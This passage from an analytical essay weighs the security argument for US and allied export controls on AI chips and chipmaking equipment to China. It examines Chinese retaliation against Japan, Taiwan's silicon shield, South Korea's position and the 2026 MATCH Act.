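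A chip cutoff is therefore more useful as a threat before a war, or in a war that lasts for years. Either way, it works only if China has not yet replaced the chips or stockpiled enough to outlast the cutoff. The threat must also be conditional, because if China's leaders expect Washington to cut them off whatever they do, holding back from attacking Taiwan would not protect their supply. American policy has made it hard to believe a promise to keep selling, since the Trump administration reversed its own ban on the H20 within months. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States a less credible supplier and speeds up China's search for alternatives.

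Taiwan's own role weakens the threat further. A blockade or invasion would probably stop TSMC's production of the H200 whatever Washington decided. China would already have to count that loss as a cost of attacking. (Someone who favours selling could reply that this is the point, because a China that needs TSMC's chips has one more reason to leave Taiwan alone.)

Huang's claims about China's strength are also hard to reconcile with the idea that selling chips creates a lever. He told Patel that China already had plenty of chips and enough energy to make up for their lower quality by using more of them. If so, losing Nvidia's chips would hardly hurt China, and if not, each sale makes China stronger until the cut-off. The lever is worth having only if suddenly losing the chips would hurt China more than using them had helped it.

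That could be true if years of CUDA code left Chinese developers unable to switch to other chips quickly. Patel doubted it, because Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Huang answered that switching took a lot of work. Patel also said that Tesla's cars and Apple's phones had sold well in China for years, yet Chinese competitors still rose. "We are not a car," said Huang, who thinks people change cars far more easily than computing systems.

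### Beijing's response

The Chinese government has its own policy on how much its companies may depend on American technology. Triolo writes that it reacted badly to American talk of addiction in 2025 and probably told companies not to buy the H20. In July 2026, *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) reported that analysts expected the government to now allow limited H200 purchases to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

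China's limits were tight. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report in The Information that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, all for training. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first deliveries arrived in August, most of each company's American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

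Chinese companies clearly wanted more. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow. Nvidia's software still has a strong hold, according to the headline of a DIGITIMES article, *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026). So Huang is right that Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, but their government can decide how far that dependence goes.

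Bresnick (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that Beijing is buying American chips while working to replace them. It has told data centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chip plants to get half their tools from Chinese manufacturers. Bresnick thinks looser controls make this easier, because Chinese AI companies can stay near the frontier while the domestic chip industry catches up. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, expect China to stop buying from Nvidia once Huawei’s chips are good enough. If they are right, any leverage the United States had from chip sales in 2027 could be gone by 2035.

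### Whether controls cause Chinese self-reliance

Supporters of selling often blame the controls for China's drive to make its own chips. Feith answers that the drive came first, and Smith and Burack give the dates. China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014. In 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a plan to reduce its reliance on foreign technology, and in 2020 Xi told government and industry to replace imports. The broad American chip controls began only in October 2022.

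The first two dates are better evidence than the third, because the United States began restricting sales to Chinese telecommunications companies between 2016 and 2019, and Xi's 2020 order may have been partly a reaction to American pressure. The controls could also have sped up an existing policy.

Chipmaking equipment shows how that might happen. A new toolmaker needs chip plants that will try its machines and help fix them, but a plant that can buy proven American machines has little reason to take the risk. The controls stopped many Chinese plants from buying those machines. Triolo says each of these plants became a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers, especially in memory chips, which don't need the most advanced lithography. Toolmakers could then apply what they had learned to processors.

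Bresnick thinks strict controls would now add little to China's efforts at self-reliance, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut it off at any time and will keep subsidising its own industry during any pause. This is compatible with Triolo's account of the past, since the controls may have sped up those efforts after 2022 and lifting them may still fail to slow them down.

Chinese state media make the same prediction as Huang. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese experts who say tighter curbs could prompt more home-grown innovation. The prediction could still be true even though China's government would benefit if American officials believed it.

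### The case for narrower controls

Before October 2022, the United States concentrated its controls on military buyers. The simplest form of narrow control would return to that approach, but few of the critics go that far. Triolo criticizes the "small yard, high fence" policy, Sullivan's name for strict limits on a small number of critical technologies. Triolo argues that the limits kept expanding until they covered whole supply chains, and that the US government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 rules.

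One of Triolo's examples is the line between advanced and ordinary processors. The 2022 rules drew it at the 16- and 14-nanometre manufacturing processes, although leading companies were already using the newer 7- and 5-nanometre ones. The government had to keep changing its limits on AI chips because Nvidia redesigned its products to fit each version. Triolo wants a sliding scale that moves with the industry, and a standing panel of technical experts to advise on it. He suggests redefining the cutting edge as Nvidia's Rubin generation or the later Feynman. Under that definition, China could presumably buy even Blackwell chips.

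Triolo also describes the burden on allies. The United States applied its rules to chips from Taiwan and drew the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into the controls. Samsung and SK Hynix now need American permission to equip their memory plants in China. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, adds that Washington's changes of direction have left the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. The White House was relaxing limits on the H200 while Congress pushed to tighten the controls, and Chatham House called the result "the worst of both worlds".

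Chatham House gives three reasons why chip controls protect less than their supporters hope. Smugglers evade them, developers find ways to get more from each chip, and much of the benefit of AI comes from using it widely, for which smaller models are often enough. But it recommends adding limits on large training runs, access to cloud computing and how people use finished models, and coordinating them with allies, rather than narrowing the controls. Chatham House therefore supports the criticism of chip controls more than it supports the proposal to restrict only military users.

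### Military-civil fusion

To restrict only military users, a government has to identify them. Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 set up a commission, which he chaired, to carry it out. The policy encourages the PLA to buy from private companies, and it encourages companies, universities and military institutes to share research and facilities. An American official deciding on a licence can check who is buying a chip, but has little chance of predicting who will benefit from it three years later.

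Triolo thinks American officials make too much of this. He calls the policy vague, says that every country's military tries to use civilian technology, and notes that leading American AI companies openly work with the US armed forces. These are fair reasons not to treat the policy as uniquely sinister. But if civilian and military AI overlap everywhere, they overlap in China too, so narrow control is no easier to enforce.

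Bresnick describes two ways the PLA can benefit from American chips. In one, the PLA gets the chips itself, probably through distributors. Georgetown researchers examined thousands of the PLA's public procurement documents and found requests for American-designed chips, including some that US export controls cover. In the other, a Chinese company trains a model on American chips and the PLA adopts the model. DeepSeek's models, which the company trained on Nvidia hardware, appear repeatedly in the same documents.

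The second route is harder for narrow controls to block. Triolo says there is no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government, but the PLA doesn't need the company's help. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit can download them like anyone else. A ban on sales to military buyers wouldn't prevent this, even if every Chinese company obeyed it and military-civil fusion didn't exist.

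The US government hasn't settled which Chinese companies are military. The Defense Department has said Alibaba and Tencent are associated with China's military, but the Commerce Department approved both to buy H200 chips. In February 2026, the Defense Department published an updated list of Chinese military companies, then withdrew it under pressure from the White House.

### Where the rival views are strongest

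The dependence argument is stronger for rented compute than for chips China owns, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer within minutes and the customer keeps none of the compute. Rhodium examines a deal in which Chinese companies would rent American compute through large American cloud providers. It compares this deal with a strict alternative that would end H200 licences and enforce the rules on smuggling and remote access. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

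| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given rate of Chinese production, strict controls leave the larger gap. But if Huang is right that controls make Chinese production grow quickly, while access to American compute keeps it slow, the figure for 2030 is 5 under either policy. Strict controls would still put China further behind in 2027, but by 2030 they would have no advantage, and the United States would have given up the ability to switch off the compute China rents. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule appears to leave room for such rentals.

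Even cutting off access to American-owned data centres would mainly affect Chinese companies. The PLA would be foolish to run its wartime systems in them, so a cut-off would slow the training of new models and disrupt civilian services but would not disarm the PLA. It would also have this effect only if Beijing had let its companies depend on those data centres, and its handling of the H200 makes that doubtful.

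The best evidence for narrower controls concerns the harm that the current ones do to the US armed forces. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. Triolo regards this as a response to the American controls and expects China never to approve sales for US military use. He says that all American missile guidance systems contain such magnets and that new sources are years away. A missile shortage would reduce US security even in the narrow military sense, so it should be counted in premise 4 along with whatever security the controls provide.

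Whether a control is worth its drawbacks depends on the item. Bresnick wants stricter controls, but he calls them a delaying tactic and accepts that several military uses of AI, particularly recognizing objects in images, don't necessarily require advanced chips. Triolo would lift all the controls on memory. His case is fairly good for flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers, but much weaker for DRAM, the kind of chip used in high-bandwidth memory.

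## What the argument means for states near the fighting

A country that expects to fight China has more to gain than most from limiting the PLA's access to advanced AI. How much it can limit that access depends on what its companies make. The table rates the five frontline states on both. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the United States would intervene.

| Country | Exposure to a Taiwan war | Power to withhold AI technology | Likely Chinese retaliation |
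|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Certain | Very high (chip fabrication) | Military pressure, trade bans |
| Japan | High | High (chipmaking equipment) | Cuts in rare earths and tungsten |
| Philippines | High | Very low | Pressure at sea, limits on farm exports |
| South Korea | Moderate | High (high-bandwidth memory) | Pressure on Korean factories and shops in China |
| Australia | Moderate | Very low | Tariffs and bans on farm goods and coal |

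By the reasoning of the worked example, the Philippines may have more to gain from restrictions than South Korea, because a war is more likely to draw it in. But the Philippines has almost nothing to withhold, while South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory.

The Philippines and Australia therefore depend on restrictions that other governments impose. If Japan's equipment controls weaken the PLA, both countries are safer, but China retaliates against Japan. A Japanese government that considered only its own safety would ignore this benefit to its neighbours, so it might restrict less than the five countries together would want.

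### Abandonment and entrapment

Alliance politics gives these countries other reasons to join American controls or stay out of them. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, a 1984 article by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, describes two risks an ally may fear. One is abandonment, in which its partner leaves the alliance or fails to help in a crisis. The other is entrapment, in which its partner drags it into a war over interests it doesn't share, or shares only in part. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. If a government backs its partner firmly, the partner is less likely to abandon it but may take more risks and expect it to follow. Keeping its distance makes a government harder to drag into a war, but it may then find itself alone when it needs help.

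An ally that fears abandonment has a reason to join the chip controls. Washington has wanted its allies' help with them since 2022, and an ally that gives up sales to provide it shows that it is worth defending. But joining may also convince China that the country has already chosen its side in a war, which is a reason to stay out for an ally that fears entrapment.

Neither fear depends on whether AI would matter in the fighting. A government could join the controls just to please Washington, or stay out even though it thinks Chinese AI is very dangerous. An ally's decision is therefore weak evidence of whether it accepts the security-only argument.

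Export controls are also a fairly mild commitment. They don't oblige anyone to fight, and a government could refuse to sell China etching machines and still bar American bombers from its airfields.

### Japan's equipment controls

Japan is highly exposed to a war with China and has a lot of leverage over chipmaking. Its companies make nearly 30 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Tokyo Electron supplies almost all the machines that coat wafers for EUV lithography and then develop the printed pattern.

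On 31 March 2023 Japan's trade ministry announced that exporters would need a licence for 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect on 23 July. *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists eleven types for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rule covers every destination, but exporters can use a simplified bulk licence for 42 countries and regions. For the other 160 or so, including China, they need an individual licence.

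Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the controls "apply to all regions and are not meant to target any one country", the Taipei Times reported. The ministry would check whether a buyer might divert a machine to military use, and shipments would continue if there was no such danger. He also denied coordinating with the United States, although Washington had lobbied Japan for months.

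The neutral wording was useful because Japan's foreign minister was about to make the first visit to Beijing by a holder of that office in more than three years. It also suited Japan's export-control system, which grew out of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, whose founding document rules out measures directed against any one state. But Beijing immediately warned against moves to "politicise, instrumentalise and weaponise" trade (Hasegawa and Hiyama, 2023, *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment*). Arab News Japan linked the controls to China's growing military pressure on Taiwan.

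Nishimura's stated reason is narrower than the security-only argument. Under his test, a Chinese factory that makes chips for civilian data centres could buy a Japanese machine if the ministry was satisfied that the PLA wouldn't benefit. The security-only argument would count against that sale, because the data centres might later train a model that the PLA adopts. Japan seems to have had this broader concern too, since its list covers the equipment a factory needs to make leading-edge chips for any customer.

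Nishimura faced the economic objection in February 2023, before the rule existed. A questioner at a press conference said that China accounted for 33 per cent of Japanese equipment makers' overseas sales and asked whether joining the American strategy would harm Japan. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), he replied that strict controls were necessary for "international peace and security" and added that companies hadn't reported any significant direct effect from the American rules. Putting security first is easier when the expected losses are small, so his answer doesn't show what Japan would do if they were large.

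### Gaps and later additions

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* describes several weaknesses in the Japanese rules. Japan began enforcing them nearly four months after announcing them, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5 billion in 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan. Japanese officials don't presume they should refuse a licence, whereas American officials generally did for controlled chips. Japanese engineers can still help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which American engineers can't do without a licence.

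Japan has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule either. In 2019 it restricted sales of hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. A Japanese company could try something similar with equipment, although moving production of a complex machine is much harder.

Japan has since tightened the rules several times. In May 2025 it added quantum computers, further chipmaking tools and technology for the newest transistor designs to its control list. In October 2025 it began requiring exporters to check who would use ordinary chips and inspection equipment that weren't advanced enough to be on that list. The ministry also expanded its list of foreign organisations subject to extra checks to 835, which now includes those that raise concerns about conventional weapons as well as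 weapons of mass destruction (METI, 2025). A February 2026 rule closed a gap that had let exporters ship controlled reprogrammable chips inside larger products.

The official purpose of Japan's export controls has hardly changed. METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order to Partially Amend the Foreign Exchange Order* (2025) says the controls are meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, prevent an "excess accumulation of conventional weapons" and carry out international agreements. It doesn't mention a lead in AI.

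### Takaichi's remarks and China's response

On 7 November 2025 an opposition lawmaker asked Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, what sort of Taiwan crisis would count as a "survival-threatening situation", the legal test for Japanese forces to fight for a partner. *Japan's Stance on Taiwan's Security is Good for the Status Quo and Asian Security*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports her as saying that a line of private Chinese ships around Taiwan wouldn't qualify but that warships and armed force would. *Tensions flare between Japan and China over PM Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (Michigan Public, 2025) translates her as saying only that their use "could be" such a situation. Neither version is a promise to fight, since the government would still have to decide.

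Three days later, Takaichi told lawmakers that she should avoid being so explicit about particular scenarios, according to Asia News Network's *Japan PM Takaichi reflects on Taiwan comments* (2025). But she refused to withdraw the remarks, saying they matched the government's existing view.

China discouraged travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026, its commerce ministry banned exports to Japan of dual-use goods for the armed forces, for military production, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military. The last category also lets officials block sales to civilian companies, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*. Companies in other countries that pass such goods to Japan can face fines or criminal prosecution.

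The ban resembles the American chip controls more than the Japanese ones. It names a country, applies to foreign companies and treats civilian buyers as possible military suppliers. China also gives security as its reason. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to get nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

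In February 2026 the Chinese ministry barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese companies and put 20 more on a watch list (The Maritime Executive, *Japan Follows Up on Pledge to Strengthen Taiwan Posture*, 2026). In June it added 20 names to each list. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) says those on the new watch list were put there because China couldn't verify how they would use the goods. American officials say much the same about Chinese chip buyers.

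The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) describes the effects up to June. China had sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths used in high-performance magnets, since October 2025. Exports of some forms of tungsten, which Japan's car industry needs for precision tools, had been zero since January. Companies were drawing down stockpiles and recycling more. Mitsubishi Materials already got about 70 per cent of its tungsten from scrap.

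China could have done much more. It kept exporting light rare earths, and the newspaper judged the cuts less severe than those of 2010, when China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan during an earlier dispute. The newspaper thought Beijing wanted to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

Some of the pressure falls on the industry that gives Japan its leverage. Chipmaking equipment needs yttrium, another rare earth, and Chinese supplies of it to Japan had almost stopped. In September, China also began demanding deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking material* (2026) notes that Japan leads the world in the ultrapure kind. China says Japanese companies were selling the gas too cheaply.

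### What Japan's experience says about retaliation

The timing of China's responses matters for premise 4, the claim that restrictions gain more security than they lose. After the equipment controls of 2023, China mostly limited itself to protests. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports that August, but the rule applied to all countries. Japan added more chip controls in May and October 2025, but China imposed its broad ban on dual-use goods only after Takaichi spoke about Taiwan. This suggests that China punishes an ally much more harshly for saying it might fight than for withholding some machines.

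The evidence is thin because Japan's controls left much of the trade in place. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan went further, and that Toyota was worried about losing access to critical minerals. The mineral cuts might therefore have come earlier if Japan had banned all equipment sales to China.

In November 2025 Hei Seki, a Japanese lawmaker whom China has banned from entering, proposed using chipmaking tools as a threat. If China signalled a cut in rare earth supplies, he said, Japan should hint that it might join the United States in restricting China's access to the tools. The Taipei Times put these tools at about 12 per cent of Japan's exports to China. His proposal differs from the security-only argument because it requires Japan to keep selling the tools as long as China keeps supplying rare earths, whereas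 someone who thinks the tools endanger Japan would want to stop selling them anyway.

Japan doesn't seem to have used the threat. In *What Is the MATCH Act?* (2026), Hamamoto found no new Japanese list controls aimed at chipmaking equipment in 2026, as of early October. The government has instead considered bringing a case at the World Trade Organization over China's export-control law, according to METI (2026). It has also joined a Group of Seven promise to rely on no single country for more than 60 per cent of its rare earths by 2030.

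Japan's experience also shows how little protection an ally may get for joining the controls. Its equipment rules had been in force for more than two years by November 2025, yet Takaichi's remarks drew little public support from Washington, which reportedly frustrated her government, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Are Japan Weapons Exports to Taiwan Conceivable in a Future Strait War?* (2026). A month later Trump agreed to let China buy the H200. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan had asked for American help getting China to ease its rare-earth limits. Japan Today's *Takaichi leaves China without summit with Xi on APEC sidelines* reports that she left a regional summit in China in November without formal talks with Xi.

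Japan may still have a reason to adopt the controls if it fears abandonment, because refusing might weaken American support further. But so far the controls haven't brought Japan reliable help against Chinese retaliation.

### Taiwan and the silicon shield

Premise 1 needs little defence in Taiwan, and TSMC gives the island more power over Chinese AI than any other frontline state has. American rules already bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, but Taiwan has reasons to enforce limits of its own. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. After the discovery, TSMC also stopped supplying a Chinese design company whose order matched the chip.

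In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its list of controlled buyers, along with about 600 other organisations from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need a government licence to export controlled high-tech goods to any of them. The trade authority cited the spread of weapons and other national security concerns. Earlier that year, CSIS had found that no American ally publicly placed such controls on Chinese AI and chip companies. Taiwan's controls cover more than finished chips, which matters because Bloomberg reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build chip plants in southern China for a network linked to Huawei.

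China has less trade leverage over Taiwan than over Japan. In July 2025 it banned dual-use exports to eight Taiwanese organisations, including the main aircraft maker and the military's research institute. But that October, Taiwan's economy ministry said most of the rare earths the island needs come from Europe, the United States and Japan. China can also send more aircraft and ships around the island, but it was doing that long before Huawei was blacklisted.

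Taiwan also restricts the chip technology it shares with friendly countries. It treats chip processes of 14 nanometres and below as core national technology, and anyone who steals such technology for a foreign power can face up to 12 years in prison. In late 2025 officials described a rule that Taiwanese chip plants abroad must stay two generations behind the best process at home. The same principle applies to the plants TSMC is building in Arizona.

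The idea of a "silicon shield" helps explain these limits. The journalist Craig Addison introduced the term in 2000, arguing that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. President Tsai Ing-wen used it in 2021. China might hold back because an invasion would destroy factories that its own economy needs, or the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs those factories too.

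China would find it hard to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order. TSMC's chairman said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of equipment, software and materials. In a 2021 article, *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded.

Restrictions on Chinese AI weaken the shield's deterrent effect on China, because China loses less when TSMC's plants stop if it already can't buy their best chips. The United States and its allies would still lose a great deal. China's loss would also remain large, since it still gets phone processors and many other chips from Taiwan. The shield also gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, and that reason weakens as TSMC builds more plants in America. When the US commerce secretary, Howard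 Lutnick, proposed in 2025 that American factories make half of the chips America needs, Taiwan's government rejected the idea.

The shield may never have deterred China much. China claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders describe unification as a national duty rather than an economic project. The prospect of losing the factories may have made them more cautious without determining whether they would attack. If so, Taiwan gives up only a little deterrence by restricting China's access to chips, and the case for its controls depends mainly on whether they leave the PLA with worse AI.

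Taiwan has no treaty ally, so fear of abandonment affects nearly everything it does. It worries less about being drawn into someone else's war, because the war people expect would be about Taiwan itself. Helping to enforce American controls is one of the few ways it can show Washington that it takes the threat from China seriously. Keeping its best factories at home gives Washington a self-interested reason to care what happens to Taiwan.

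### South Korea

South Korea could hurt Chinese AI badly by withholding high-bandwidth memory, but the United States has largely made that decision for it. According to CSIS, a December 2024 US rule covers this memory even when a company ships it from South Korea to China, though South Korea might win an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

Samsung and SK Hynix also have a lot to lose in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. In the early 2020s these plants produced roughly 40 per cent of Samsung's flash memory and a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM. The companies can't move the plants, and China could retaliate with inspections, power cuts or limits on materials, although stopping production altogether would hurt its own electronics companies.

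South Korea's own restrictions rest largely on economic grounds. According to an industry report cited by CSIS, the government has often used its industrial technology law to stop transfers to China that would harm Korean competitiveness, even when the technology had no direct link to weapons. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten people over a leak of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. Such cases may slow China's progress towards making its own high-bandwidth memory, which is the goal of the security-only argument, but South Korea would have good reason to bring them even if war were impossible.

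Economic interest can also work against the restrictions. In 2025 a state trade-security institute judged that the new Japanese and Dutch controls would have a limited effect on South Korea and might even create opportunities, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. If Korean equipment makers replaced Japanese sales, Japan would lose the business and China would still get machines, at least for the production steps where Korean ones are good enough.

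South Korean governments have long tried to avoid being drawn into a war over Taiwan. In a 2006 joint statement, South Korea accepted that American troops on its soil might need to operate elsewhere, and the United States accepted that South Koreans shouldn't be drawn into a regional conflict against their will. Lee Jae-myung said in 2024, before he became president, that South Korea should simply say "xie xie" (thank you) to both China and Taiwan. As president in August 2025, he said it would be hard to agree to a wider regional role for the American troops.

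South Korea has already faced Chinese retaliation, after it agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system meant to protect it from North Korea. China objected that the radar could see into Chinese territory. It stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China. Lotte had given up land for the system, and it later left the Chinese market. China retaliated over a defensive weapon aimed at another country, so South Korean officials have reason to doubt that it would overlook a voluntary ban on memory chips.

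Fear of entrapment explains much of this caution, but South Korea also needs American help against North Korea. It compromises by complying with American rules but adding few of its own. Its companies withhold the memory, and its government can tell Beijing that Washington gave them no choice. This arrangement would break down if Washington insisted on a Korean rule that named China. Lee's government would then have to decide how far the security-only argument applies to a country that hopes to stay out of the fighting.

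### What Australia and the Philippines can do

The Philippines assembles and tests simpler chips and sells China most of its nickel ore, while Australia supplies more than half of China's imported iron ore. Withholding these ores would hurt Chinese steelmakers but would do little to reduce the compute available to the PLA. The argument for AI controls based only on security therefore supports more modest measures.

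The most visible measure so far is a ban on Chinese models in government. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices, calling them an unacceptable security risk. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, described the approach as neutral between countries, much as Nishimura had described Japan's controls. Taiwan and several South Korean ministries also blocked DeepSeek that month. In 2023 the Philippine defence secretary told personnel to stop using apps that generate AI portraits, because the photographs they uploaded could help someone impersonate them.

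These bans protect government data, which is a sound reason for them. But premise 3 doesn't support them, because they don't leave China with less AI or worse AI. Even if a country bans its officials from using a Chinese model, its universities can still help train the next one.

Australia has more to withhold in research. In a 2018 report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Alex Joske found that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study abroad since 2007. Australia was one of the main destinations, and some of them hid their military links. Since 2024 Australian law has required a permit to pass controlled military and dual-use technology to many foreign nationals, even inside Australia. It exempts citizens of about 25 countries, not including China. The law also exempts basic research meant for publication, which covers a large part of academic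 AI. Ending that exemption would be hard to justify on security grounds, since the PLA could read the published papers anyway.

Data centres are likely to matter more as Australia and the Philippines build them. About 760 H200 chips, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, would fit in 95 standard servers. American officials can question the supplier, but they can't easily enter a building near Sydney or Manila to check who uses the chips or whether they are still there. The host government could inspect the building and require operators to report large Chinese customers. Customs officers could also look for chips being shipped to China, and the Philippines already has an export-control law they could use.

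Neither Australia nor the Philippines needs to give China much new reason for anger. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine and blocked much of the country's coal. It didn't restrict iron ore, because it had no good replacement for Australia's supply, and Australian exporters found other buyers for many of the blocked goods. China lifted most of the measures in 2023 and 2024. It had put similar pressure on the Philippines, on a smaller scale, in 2012, when Chinese inspectors let Philippine bananas rot at port during a dispute over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Today the Philippines has more to fear from the Chinese coast guard, whose ships regularly fire water cannon at Philippine vessels.

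Conventional weapons would probably protect both countries more than any limit on Chinese AI that they could impose alone. Since April 2026, Japan has allowed exports of lethal weapons to 18 partner countries. The Global Taiwan Institute expects Japan's frigates for Australia and older destroyer escorts for the Philippines to complicate China's military planning. Such ties also give them some protection if the United States abandons them, though Japan can't replace the American forces in the region.

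Australia can contribute more by helping Japan withstand retaliation. The Australian company Lynas mines rare earths in Western Australia and in 2025 began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia, becoming the first commercial producer of these metals outside China. Japan has financed Lynas since 2011, after the earlier Chinese embargo. The more Lynas supplies to Japanese magnet makers, the less harm China could do by cutting them off if Japan kept its chipmaking machines out of Chinese plants.

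## What Washington asks of its allies and withholds from them

A Chinese chip factory that needs an etching machine can buy one from Lam Research in California or from Tokyo Electron in Japan. If the US government blocks the American sale and Japan allows the Japanese one, the factory still gets its machine. Lam loses the sale to its competitor, and the Chinese military is no worse off. American officials who accept the security case therefore press other governments to impose similar restrictions.

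A few machines are exceptions. A factory needs every type of machine in its production line, so a country that is the only source of one type can hold the factory back on its own. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and no other government can undo that decision because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. But when two allies make competing versions of a machine, either can undo the other's ban by selling its own version to China.

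Allies may share the worry about China, but none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie call this a coordination problem in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), which supports tighter rules, describes a different problem, in which allies buy American tools and resell them to China. American law already covers that kind of resale, so the sale of foreign machines is the bigger gap.

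### The MATCH Act

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, and ten colleagues from both parties responded by introducing the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April 2026. The original text would require American officials to start negotiating at once with every ally that makes the equipment in question, and to list within 60 days the machines and Chinese factories they wanted to cover. After 150 days, they would have to certify that all these allies had comparable controls, or name the ones that didn't. The United States would then extend its own rules to equipment from the named countries. A single waiver could give an ally that was already changing its rules up to 90 more days.

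The United States could do this because foreign machines contain American parts. ASML's light sources, for example, come from Cymer, a company in California. The bill would let American officials claim control over a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or forbid the use of American parts in machines bound for China. ASML could hardly ignore such a rule, since it needs the same parts for its customers elsewhere.

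The bill covers all DUV immersion machines, the more capable kind, whatever their performance. It also covers several types of etching and deposition tool, including those that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. Foreign engineers could no longer repair, update or remotely diagnose this equipment for the Chinese plants the bill covers, or train the plants' staff. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix. The law would expire after five years.

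The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill at a meeting on 22 April. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a replacement text prepared for that meeting, gave allies 240 days and cut the waiver to 60 days. Press reports in late November still described a 150-day deadline.

By then congressional leaders were negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal was too broad and might slip to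 2027. But the defence bill's negotiated text came out that evening and included the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, the last step before final votes in both chambers. The new controls were not yet law, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

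### The Dutch case

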